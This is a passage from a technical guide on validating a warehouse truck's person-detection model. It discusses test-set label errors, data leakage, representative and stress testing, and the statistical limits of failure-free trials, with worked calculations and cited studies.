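*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known survey of label errors, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged suspect labels, and five people reviewed each flagged item. For the two largest sets, only a sample of the flagged items was reviewed. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for sketches. These rates are minimums because nobody reviewed the labels that the program had not flagged.

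The survey also found that larger models reproduced consistent label errors more than smaller ones did. On the mislabelled items, the larger models scored better against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. A developer who chooses the model with the highest test score may therefore choose the one that best reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

In street scenes, the most common error is a missing box. Penquitt and colleagues estimate that the original labels omit 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another driving data set, including objects in regions left unlabelled on purpose. If only clear objects at least 40 pixels high are counted, the missing boxes amount to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Even after several rounds of marking, the new labels still omit 11.6% of all visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

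An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), compared KITTI's pedestrian labels with new ones in 1,497 images. Under strict criteria, 97 pedestrians had no box and 109 had a badly placed one, together at least 18% of all pedestrians. A manufacturer may well label its own images more carefully, but the truck needs labels that are many thousands of times better.

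### The floor under a test

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer at a true rate *p*, and the labels are wrong at a rate *e*, independently of the model. There are two classes, "person" and "no person". The test counts an error whenever the model's answer differs from the label, which can happen in two ways:

- The model is wrong and the label is right, with probability *p*(1 − *e*).
- The model is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − *p*)*e*.

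If both are wrong, they agree, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The test then counts a success. Adding the two cases gives

observed error rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

For a perfect model, *p* is zero and the observed error rate is *e*. Even with the lowest rate in the 2021 survey, 0.15%, a perfect model would appear to fail 15,000 times as often as the truck's allowance of one miss in ten million permits. A model that just met the allowance would have an observed rate of 0.150%, and one a thousand times worse would have 0.160%.

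Subtracting *e* from the result doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows *e* precisely enough. An uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points in *e* shifts the estimate of *p* by about 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times the allowance.

The test team can lower the floor by rechecking every apparent failure. In a test of a million images with 0.15% wrong labels, this means reviewing about 1,500 images, which is manageable. But the review covers only images where the model and the label disagree.

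Suppose that labellers miss one person in 1,000 and the model misses the same people. The model's output matches the labels, so the test records no failure, but the true miss rate is at least 10⁻³ per encounter. At 10 encounters an hour, the truck fails to stop for someone once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as its limit allows. Adding a million more images labelled the same way would not change the test result.

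The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they are likely to be related. A person in a dark coat in a dim aisle is hard for anyone to spot, and a model trained on labels from the same team learns from that team's omissions.

### Double labelling and agreement

The usual first check is to have two annotators label each image separately. If each misses one person in 1,000 at random, both will miss the same person only one time in a million. That rate would still be ten times the truck's allowance, and it too assumes that the annotators' errors are independent.

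Engineers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa's correction for chance matters when most images contain no people. Suppose two labellers each mark 1,000 of 100,000 images as containing a person, but only 500 of these are the same images. They agree on 99% of the images, but chance alone would produce agreement on 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02%. Kappa is therefore only about 0.49, which reflects their poor agreement on which images contain people.

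A high kappa indicates good agreement between labellers, but it can hide errors in the labels. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists reviewed 1,555 labelled images of tissue. Kappa between their judgements and the original labels was 0.82, yet wrong labels were more common in three of the eight tissue types. Calculating agreement separately for each condition, such as tissue type, would reveal where errors are concentrated, but not whether the labellers follow the same mistaken rule. For example, two labellers who both leave out every half-hidden person can have a kappa of 1.

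Asking more people takes a lot of time. In the 2025 study, the most thorough process took about 229 seconds of labellers' time per box, so 50,000 boxes for the truck would take almost 3,200 hours. Less thorough corrections can be worse than none. Asking 11 people the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed.

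### Automated search for suspect labels

A program can direct reviewers to the labels most likely to be wrong, usually by running a detector and flagging its disagreements with the labels. Penquitt and colleagues found in a 2026 comparison that specialised search methods did worse than ranking the detections that matched no label by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on Cityscapes, this simple method found 44% of the known errors, and 72% of the labels it flagged were not errors. Methods that work well on artificial errors had trouble with real ones.

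Reviewing every unmatched detection, however unlikely, found over 99% of the known errors in Cityscapes, but reviewers would have to check about 67 candidates for each error. The researchers call this impractical, but it may be worth the effort for a safety-related test set of moderate size.

The search can find an unlabelled person only if the detector proposes a box around that person. In the 2025 study, up to 66% of errors went undetected, mainly because the detectors had not proposed a box where the error was. The truck's developers should search with a detector trained on different images and labels, since their own model would probably miss the same people.

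*Failing to Learn* (2017) proposes a way to search for a detector's errors without labels. The method compares the detector's output on pairs of similar images, such as two taken a moment apart, and treats inconsistencies as possible errors. This could find a person whom the truck's model misses in one image out of ten, but not a visitor whom the model misses in all ten.

### An independent reference

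To find shared misses, the test team needs a record of where people were that does not depend on the truck's images. One option is to have everybody who enters the warehouse wear a radio badge. The team can then compare the badge positions with the labels and investigate any position without a box. Visitors need badges too, because they are the most likely to arrive in dark coats.

A reference sensor also makes errors. It misses a badge with a flat battery, and unsynchronised clocks can assign a person to the wrong image, much as the laser scanner's timing displaced the boxes around cars. The team should therefore measure the sensor's miss rate and look for conditions that affect both the sensor and the labellers.

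Staged trials avoid much of this difficulty. If a volunteer kneels behind a rack at a recorded time, the team knows that a person is there even if no labeller can find one in the image. But like targeted data collection, staged trials cover only situations that somebody has thought of.

The developers should record whichever method they use. ITU's *Training and test data specification* (2023), a non-binding report on AI for health from the United Nations telecommunications agency, calls for a data specification to define the labelling protocol, including how the developers establish the reference truth and estimate labelling errors. The truck's assessor would need the same information.

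### Images with no single right answer

Labellers sometimes disagree without either being mistaken, for example about whether a person astride a bicycle is a pedestrian. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. The rule fails when a parked car hides the foot, and adding a rule for every such case makes the guidelines too long to remember.

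Developers can settle some of these questions by considering the hazard. The truck must stop for pedestrians and cyclists, so its developers can label both as "person" without deciding which is which. A car that predicts where people will go may need separate labels.

A harder question is whether a dark shape is a person at all. Schwirten and colleagues measure ambiguity from labellers' answers of "yes", "no" and "can't tell":

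ambiguity = 1 − (share of definite answers) × 2 × |share of "yes" among them − ½|.

If six of 11 labellers answer "yes", three "no" and two "can't tell", the ambiguity is 1 − (9/11) × 2 × |6/9 − ½| ≈ 0.73.

The researchers removed examples with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more from a pedestrian data set, using estimated rather than actual answers. A detector trained on the remaining examples made fewer false detections but also found slightly fewer people. This drop in detections was greatest for partly hidden people, who are more often ambiguous. The researchers recommend such pruning if the data stays representative, but it is a poor trade-off for the truck because it would discard the shape in the example above, even though twice as many labellers answered "yes" as "no".

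The truck's developers should keep these images and report results on them separately. They can also resolve many of the images by checking the rest of the recording, because a shape that is ambiguous in one image may move out from behind the rack two seconds later.

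## Keeping test data independent and representative

Correct labels don't help if the truck's model has trained on the test images or nearly identical ones, or if the test contains hardly any of the situations in which the model fails.

### Overfitting

A program that stored every training image with its label would make no errors on the training data, but it would be useless on the truck, whose camera practically never takes the same image twice. A network with millions of parameters can do something similar, called overfitting. Besides the shape of a human body, it may learn details that occur in only one image, such as a puddle next to a particular worker. Learning either kind of detail reduces the average training error, so developers can tell them apart only by testing the network on images that played no part in development.

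Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, trained a driving model called DiffusionDrive on two different selections of recorded drives. They scored each version out of 100 on a standard metric that penalises collisions and leaving the road, among other things. The two versions scored 93.8 and 93.3 on their own training scenes, but about 87 and 81 on 7,941 scenes that were new to both. Testing only on the training scenes would have missed this six-point gap.

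Overfitting is usually explained as the result of a model being too flexible for the data it has. In its 2024 publication, the IET misleadingly says that it occurs when a model has "a surfeit of data". A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten points, including their measurement errors, and may swing wildly between them. With 1,000 points, the same curve can't fit every error and instead follows the general trend. More data therefore tends to reduce overfitting. Perhaps the IET meant that extra images of ordinary scenes do not prepare a model for rare ones, which it says elsewhere. But a developer who took the explanation literally might delete images to reduce overfitting, which would probably make it worse.

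The same publication calls for independent test data but also allows developers to use test results to fine-tune the model. If they do, their test set becomes validation data and they need a new test set.

### Near-identical images

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information in development that it will not have in use. The clearest example is test images in the training data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports that an ongoing survey by Kapoor and Narayanan had listed 648 affected scientific papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

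This mistake is easy to make with video. The truck's camera takes ten images a second, so somebody who stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 nearly identical images. If a program assigns each image at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing, the chance that the image just before or just after a test image is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

*A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) compared two ways of dividing video frames between training and test data for two detectors of rubbish in rivers. With similar frames kept together instead of split at random, one detector's average precision fell from 0.672 to 0.261 and the other's from 0.747 to 0.306. The test images presumably changed as well, so part of the drop may reflect a harder test.

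The remedy is to keep all the data from a recording in the same set. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) does this with the bursts of images that wildlife cameras take whenever an animal moves. If nobody knows which images belong together, a program can compare them. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of discarded computer hardware, gives each image a 64-bit code that changes little when the image changes little. It groups images whose codes differ from a central image's code by at most six bits. Under a random split, 75% of its test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

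Even exact copies of training images can end up in test sets. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, examined a modified release of HERIDAL, a set of aerial images for finding missing people, and found that 66 of its 103 test images were byte-for-byte identical to training images. Some locations also had different codes in the training and test sets, so comparing codes would not have revealed that the places were the same. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between training and test sets in every collection it examined. Developers can find exact copies in seconds by comparing checksums, so they have little excuse for leaving them in.

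### The same places and people

Images taken months apart can still show the same place. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for driving models, contains recordings from four cities. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in its first version lie within four metres of a training scene. They split each city into separate training and test regions, which cut the overlap to 0.2%, and trained each model on both the original and the new split. On scenes that neither version of a model had trained on, three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after training on the new split. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower.

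DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at places where a drive in the original training set had passed within five metres in the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original training set also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see.

Researchers disagree about whether memorised places explain good driving scores. Poh and colleagues report that Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in one model's score there on a test with partly re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated this with two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They leave open whether the drop persists on re-rendered scenes.

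*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) showed that training and test places overlapped heavily in nuScenes, another driving data set. According to Poh and colleagues, two models that draw road maps from camera images lost more than half their accuracy once the two sets of places no longer overlapped.

Venkat and Anjali's results are closer to the truck's task. Their detector found 32.7% of people in thermal images from the published test set, but only 12.3% when they held back whole blocks of recordings. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some settings using images from the held-back blocks. They also inferred the blocks from image numbers, so the blocks may not be separate flights.

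Whether test data can come from the same place as the training data depends on where the system will work. If the truck will only work in one warehouse, test images from that warehouse are fair, as long as they were taken on different days from the training images. Even then, a model that relies on the position of the racks may fail when somebody moves them. If the manufacturer sells the truck to any warehouse, the test should use warehouses absent from the training data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a review of 128 sets of time-series data, makes a similar distinction between recognising a known individual and classifying a new one.

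Leakage can also occur when the same person appears in both the training and test sets. If 20 volunteers in dark coats each walk past the truck 50 times, a random split of the 1,000 recordings will almost certainly put all 20 people in both sets. The model may then recognise their particular coats. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) calls this subject leakage. To prevent it, the developers should keep all of each volunteer's recordings in the same set.

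### Preprocessing and repeated tests

Developers often prepare all their data before they split it. For example, they might calculate the average brightness across all images, including the test images, and subtract it from each one. This breaks the rule of independence but may do little harm. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared several such mistakes on eight small data sets, using AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

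| Mistake | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values using all the data | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values using all the data | −0.001 |
| Adding copies of a fifth of the test samples to the training data | +0.015 |
| Selecting input features using all the labels | +0.019 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, using all the labels | +0.024 |

The last mistake involved a random category that carried no information, so any systematic gain came from leaked labels. In a further experiment, the gain fell from 0.059 with about two samples per category to 0.006 with 50, because each test label made up a smaller share of the average in the larger categories.

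In experiments on 2,047 data sets, Roth also found that rescaling and similar steps add almost nothing. Both researchers used tables of numbers, so the sizes of these effects may be different for images. The distinction between steps that use labels and steps that don't is still useful. For instance, choosing the truck's detection threshold on the test images would use their labels. Splitting the data before any of these steps is safest and takes no extra work.

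Leakage can also happen through the developers' decisions. Suppose they build ten versions of the truck's model, all of which miss 1% of people, and test each on the same 1,000 people. Each version will miss ten people on average, but the counts will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will typically miss only five or six. If the developers choose that version and report its test result, the reported miss rate will be little more than half the true one, even though no test image was in the training set.

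In Roth's experiments, choosing the best of ten configurations by test score raised the AUC by an average of 0.040 compared with choosing one at random. Part of this gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. The gain from choosing the best-scoring of ten random starting points is almost entirely spurious, and it fell below 0.01 in data sets of 5,000 samples. That result should give the truck's developers little reassurance, because luck in their case depends on the number of misses. Ten misses in a million images are as subject to chance as ten misses in 1,000. The developers should compare versions on validation data and save the test set for the version they intend to install.

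### Degrees of independence

The weakest form of independence is to use separate samples from the same recordings. This shows whether the model has memorised individual images, but the site, people and camera are the same.

Collecting the test data separately is a stronger way to keep it independent. The manufacturer records the test images in another warehouse, with other people and a different camera of the same type. A model that relies on the racks in the first warehouse will then do worse on the test.

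If a separate team handles testing and the developers never see the test images, the developers can't tune the model to them, even unintentionally. The testers may also think of conditions that the developers overlooked, such as a person on a ladder.

This last benefit largely disappears if both teams work from the same specification. The engineers' list of conditions omitted the plastic curtain at the cold store. A test team that collects images from that list will not photograph anyone behind a curtain, even if it visits a new warehouse and hires new volunteers. The two sets will have the same gap even though they share no images, places or people. A shared labelling rule can have the same effect.

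The test team should write its own list of conditions, starting from the hazard and a visit to the site. Comparing it with the developers' list gives a rough estimate of how many conditions both teams missed. Suppose the developers list 40 conditions and the testers list 35, with 28 on both lists. The testers found 28 of the developers' 40, or 70%. If they also found 70% of all the conditions that exist, there are 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 47, so three are missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because a condition that one team overlooks is often hard for the other to think of too.

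### The Epic sepsis model

Testing a model at new sites can reveal how much its performance varies. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Independent researchers then tested it at other hospitals, including in a 2021 study. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in such studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good.

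*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several possible reasons for the poor results. One is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent predictive ability may have come from the doctors' own suspicions. Test data built to the same specification would include the same input and so would hide the problem.

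Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using data recorded after installation. It performed better than the first version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same encounters. But each site had adapted it to local records beforehand, so the results do not show how it would perform at a hospital that skipped this step.

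The sites still differed after this adaptation. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Venkat and Anjali had a similar problem with a standard person detector. Thresholds they set at one location produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended at new locations. The truck's threshold of 0.5 therefore needs to be rechecked in every new warehouse.

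The 60% also leaves out some of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues disregarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet. They therefore excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then, who made up 30% of the cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. The study states the exclusion openly, but a hospital that expected warnings for 60% of all its sepsis patients would get fewer.

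### Representative and stress test sets

A representative test set contains each condition about as often as it occurs in operation. For example, the manufacturer could record every encounter during randomly chosen shifts over a year. The share of people the model misses is an estimate of its miss rate in the warehouse. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of encounters, which the next section covers. But such a set contains few rare cases. If one person in 10,000 wears a dark coat, a sample of 10,000 encounters has a 37% chance of containing none.

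A stress test set consists mainly of hard cases, such as people in dark coats or half hidden behind racks. It is much better at finding faults than a representative set, but its overall miss rate can't be used to estimate the miss rate in the warehouse, because the testers decided how many hard cases to include.

Engineers can link the two with the same weighting as for the camera faults. They multiply the share of people missed in each condition by that condition's share of encounters, then add the results.

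Suppose the testers collect 1,000 encounters in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Share of warehouse encounters | People missed out of 1,000 | Contribution to miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 98.99% | 1 | 0.099% |
| Half hidden | 1% | 50 | 0.050% |
| Dark coat | 0.01% | 600 | 0.006% |
| **All** | **100%** | **651 out of 3,000** | **0.155%** |

The model misses 21.7% of the people in the stress test but only about 0.155% of those in the warehouse. At 10 encounters an hour, the truck would fail to stop for somebody about once every 65 hours.

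The largest contribution to the estimated overall rate comes from a single missed person in the easiest condition, clear view. With no misses there, the estimate would have been 0.056%, and with two it would have been 0.254%. The testers put two thirds of their effort into hard cases, which was sensible for finding faults but left the estimate very uncertain.

Reweighting also requires typical samples within each condition. If the testers searched for images of dark coats that the model misses and kept only those, the miss rate for dark coats would be 100%, and no weighting could correct it. The conditions' shares must come from the warehouse in question. A condition missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous.

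### Results for each condition

The overall miss rate can fall while the model becomes more dangerous for some people. Suppose a new version of the truck's model misses only 25 of the 1,000 half-hidden people, but all 1,000 people in dark coats. The overall miss rate falls from 0.155% to 0.134%, so a developer who looks only at that rate will install the new version. The truck will never stop for a visitor in a dark coat, whereas the old version stopped for four out of ten.

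In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind. They trained the second Epic model on patients from early 2023 in a Massachusetts hospital group and tested it on 198,494 encounters there in 2024. The overall AUC was 0.89. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. The AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of all sepsis cases. The overall AUC was higher largely because the model also got credit for ranking seriously ill patients above those well enough to go home.

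An average score can also hide whether a model got slightly worse everywhere or failed badly in more scenes. When Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on separate regions, its average score fell by about six points, mostly because the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The average for the other scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

The manufacturer should therefore set a maximum miss rate for each condition before the test. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept a bad result for dark coats because that result barely affects the average.

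## How much failure-free testing or operation can prove

A maximum miss rate is of little use unless the test is large enough to show that the model meets it. Suppose the truck's model detects all 1,000 people in a representative test. A model that misses one person in 1,000 on average would still have a 37% chance of doing the same.

### The number of trials

Let *p* be the probability that the model misses a person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The test must be long enough that a model with miss rate *p* would rarely get through it. For a confidence level *C*, its chance of doing so should be 1 − *C*:

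(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

The calculation for 95% confidence uses ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. For a system that runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/λ.

The truck must fail less than 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or less than 10⁻⁷ times per encounter at 10 encounters an hour. It therefore needs about 30 million encounters without a miss. That takes 3 million hours, or 342 years for one truck running day and night. At SIL 4, the formula gives 300 million hours. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, quote the same figure and note that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice.

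The 95% means that a truck exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a truck that passes is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the truck was to be below the limit before the test. Even a truck ten times better than the limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours, and so of not passing.

### A fleet, and a single failure

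A hundred trucks with the same model can share the work and finish in about 3.4 years. Large faults would appear much sooner. A fault that causes 10⁻³ failures per hour, like the one with dark coats, has a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 hours of operation, which the fleet completes in 30 hours. But if the trucks only just meet the limit, they will on average fail to stop for three people during the trial, so something else has to protect those people.

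If the model misses somebody, the manufacturer needs more hours to support the same claim. The table gives the total hours needed for 95% confidence, assuming nobody changes the model after a failure.

| Failures in the trial | Hours needed | One truck | 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 542 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 719 years | 7.2 years |
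| 5 | 10.5 million | 1,200 years | 12.0 years |

The manufacturer has to choose a row before the trial. If it plans to stop at 3 million hours with no failures but continue to 4.7 million after one failure, a truck whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real operation, that somebody judges each result correctly and that the system stays the same. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria, requires the first two for certification, through a precise statistical definition of the application domain and a test on independent samples from it.

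Independence fails most obviously when testers count images instead of people. Suppose the manufacturer reports 30 million images without a miss, with 50 images of each person. A standard correction for clustered data is

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of images, *m* the number per person and *r* the correlation between results for the same person. If *r* is 0.9, the 30 million images are worth about 665,000 independent ones. They support a miss rate below 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 45 times the truck's allowance. A test without failures provides no way to estimate *r*, since all its results are identical, so the cautious choice is to set *r* to 1 and count the 600,000 people.

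Even that may overstate the evidence. If the trucks work among the same 200 employees, 30 million encounters average 150,000 per employee. If the model's misses depend mainly on a person's build and clothing, the trial has sampled little more than 200 cases. That could only support a claim that the model misses fewer than 1.5% of people.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor, rather than each sensor reading, as one trial. They add that successive decisions may still influence one another, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

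The trials must also be representative. Suppose one in every 10,000 people at a warehouse is a visitor in a dark coat. Thirty million encounters there would include about 3,000 with such visitors, but the same number at a trial site that admits no visitors may include nobody in a dark coat.

Misses are hard to notice because a missed person usually steps aside and nothing happens. If reviewers notice only a random half of the misses, the manufacturer needs twice as many hours. No number of hours is enough if reviewers overlook the same people as the model, which may happen when wrong labels hide those people. Needless stops are also hard to judge. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

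Finally, the count applies to one version of the model. If the manufacturer retrains the model every month, 100 trucks collect only 73,000 hours on each version. A month without failures supports a limit of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is 41 times too high. The manufacturer would need more than 4,000 trucks to complete the trial between updates. It could argue that each update is an improvement, but it would need evidence that the update introduced no new fault.

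### Butler and Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot rely on testing alone when the permitted failure rate is very low. They concern conventional software, but the same arithmetic applies to a trained model.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a single test specimen would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 specimens at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

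They then examine two ways around this. The first is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The second is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each output and fail independently, each can be far less reliable than the combined system. But somebody has to show that they fail independently. Suppose each program fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and two of them fail together 10⁻⁵ times per hour. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. In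 an experiment by Knight and Leveson, joint failures among 27 versions of a program were much more common than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The truck's limit of 10⁻⁶ falls in the range they call moderate, so a large fleet could in principle demonstrate it, but a manufacturer doesn't have such a fleet before it sells its first truck.

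Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a perfect record implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, they calculate that after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

If the fleet runs for 3.4 years without a failure, it therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 3.4 years without one.

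Testing and repair also bring diminishing returns, because programmers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A development method's past success also gives only limited assurance. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of five projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the sixth at 6/7, or 86%.

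Readers have often taken the paper to set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading in a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, saying that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. They also report that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to how the results are judged.

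For example, if each of the truck's encounters lasts five seconds, 100 computers could replay 30 million of them in 17 days. The manufacturer would find it harder to obtain 30 million encounters that are independent, representative and correctly labelled.

Engineers still disagree about how much to use such numbers. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

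### Bayesian methods and prior evidence

The formula that gives 3 million hours leaves out everything engineers knew before the trial, such as the results for each condition in earlier tests. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the trial results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and an optimistic one can produce almost any answer.

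Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour". The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence after the trial. If the trial has no failures, this worst prior places 90% of the probability exactly at 10⁻⁷ and the other 10% just above the limit. Salako and Muhammad's result, converted to hours, gives

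confidence = *a*e^(−ε*T*) ÷ [*a*e^(−ε*T*) + (1 − *a*)e^(−*bT*)],

where *a* is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to, *b* the limit and *T* the hours without failure. For the truck, ε is 10⁻⁷ and *b* is 10⁻⁶.

| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁷ per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁶ | 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 3.7 years |
| 75% | 2.1 million | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 11 months |
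| 95% | None | None |

A well-founded prior of 90% therefore cuts the trial by almost three quarters. In the last row, the assessor believed the conclusion before the trial began. Most of the argument is now about the prior. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong. For the truck, a 90% prior would mean believing that the model misses fewer than one person in 100 million, which no test of ordinary size comes close to showing.

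A failure increases the required hours more here than in the classical calculation. With the 90% prior, one failure raises the total from 0.83 million to about 5.4 million hours, provided the assessor is also certain that no such truck could have a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without this lower limit, the worst prior allows only for a perfect truck or an unacceptable one. A perfect truck cannot fail, so after one failure the confidence that the truck is acceptable is zero, however long it then runs.

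Salako and Muhammad show that the type of failure also matters. A log may record that a classifier made an error without recording whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They find that an assessor working from such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even with conservative methods. The truck's log should therefore distinguish missed people from needless stops.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. An operator may find this more useful than confidence in a failure rate.

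These calculations still assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for possible correlation between results. In one example, an assessor starts 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence first rises and then falls.

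The fall is understandable because, after a very long perfect record, the assessor has to consider that the tests may be too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. A truck whose log records only its stops would have such a record, because the log would omit any misses. The manufacturer can test for unnoticed failures by sending dummies that the model is known to miss into the aisle and checking whether the log records the misses.

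### Making up the shortfall

Analysis can supply some of the missing evidence. Engineers can calculate the truck's stopping distance and check the few lines of code that reject overexposed images. Braband and Schäbe want assessors to examine the AI model also, and to give the model part of the system's allowance for random failures. They treat its errors as statistical, although the same image will produce the same error every time.

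Such analysis is not enough for a neural network. A proof might show that no small change in brightness can turn a particular detection into a miss, but it would not cover a coat that appears in none of the images. Littlewood and Strigini note more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

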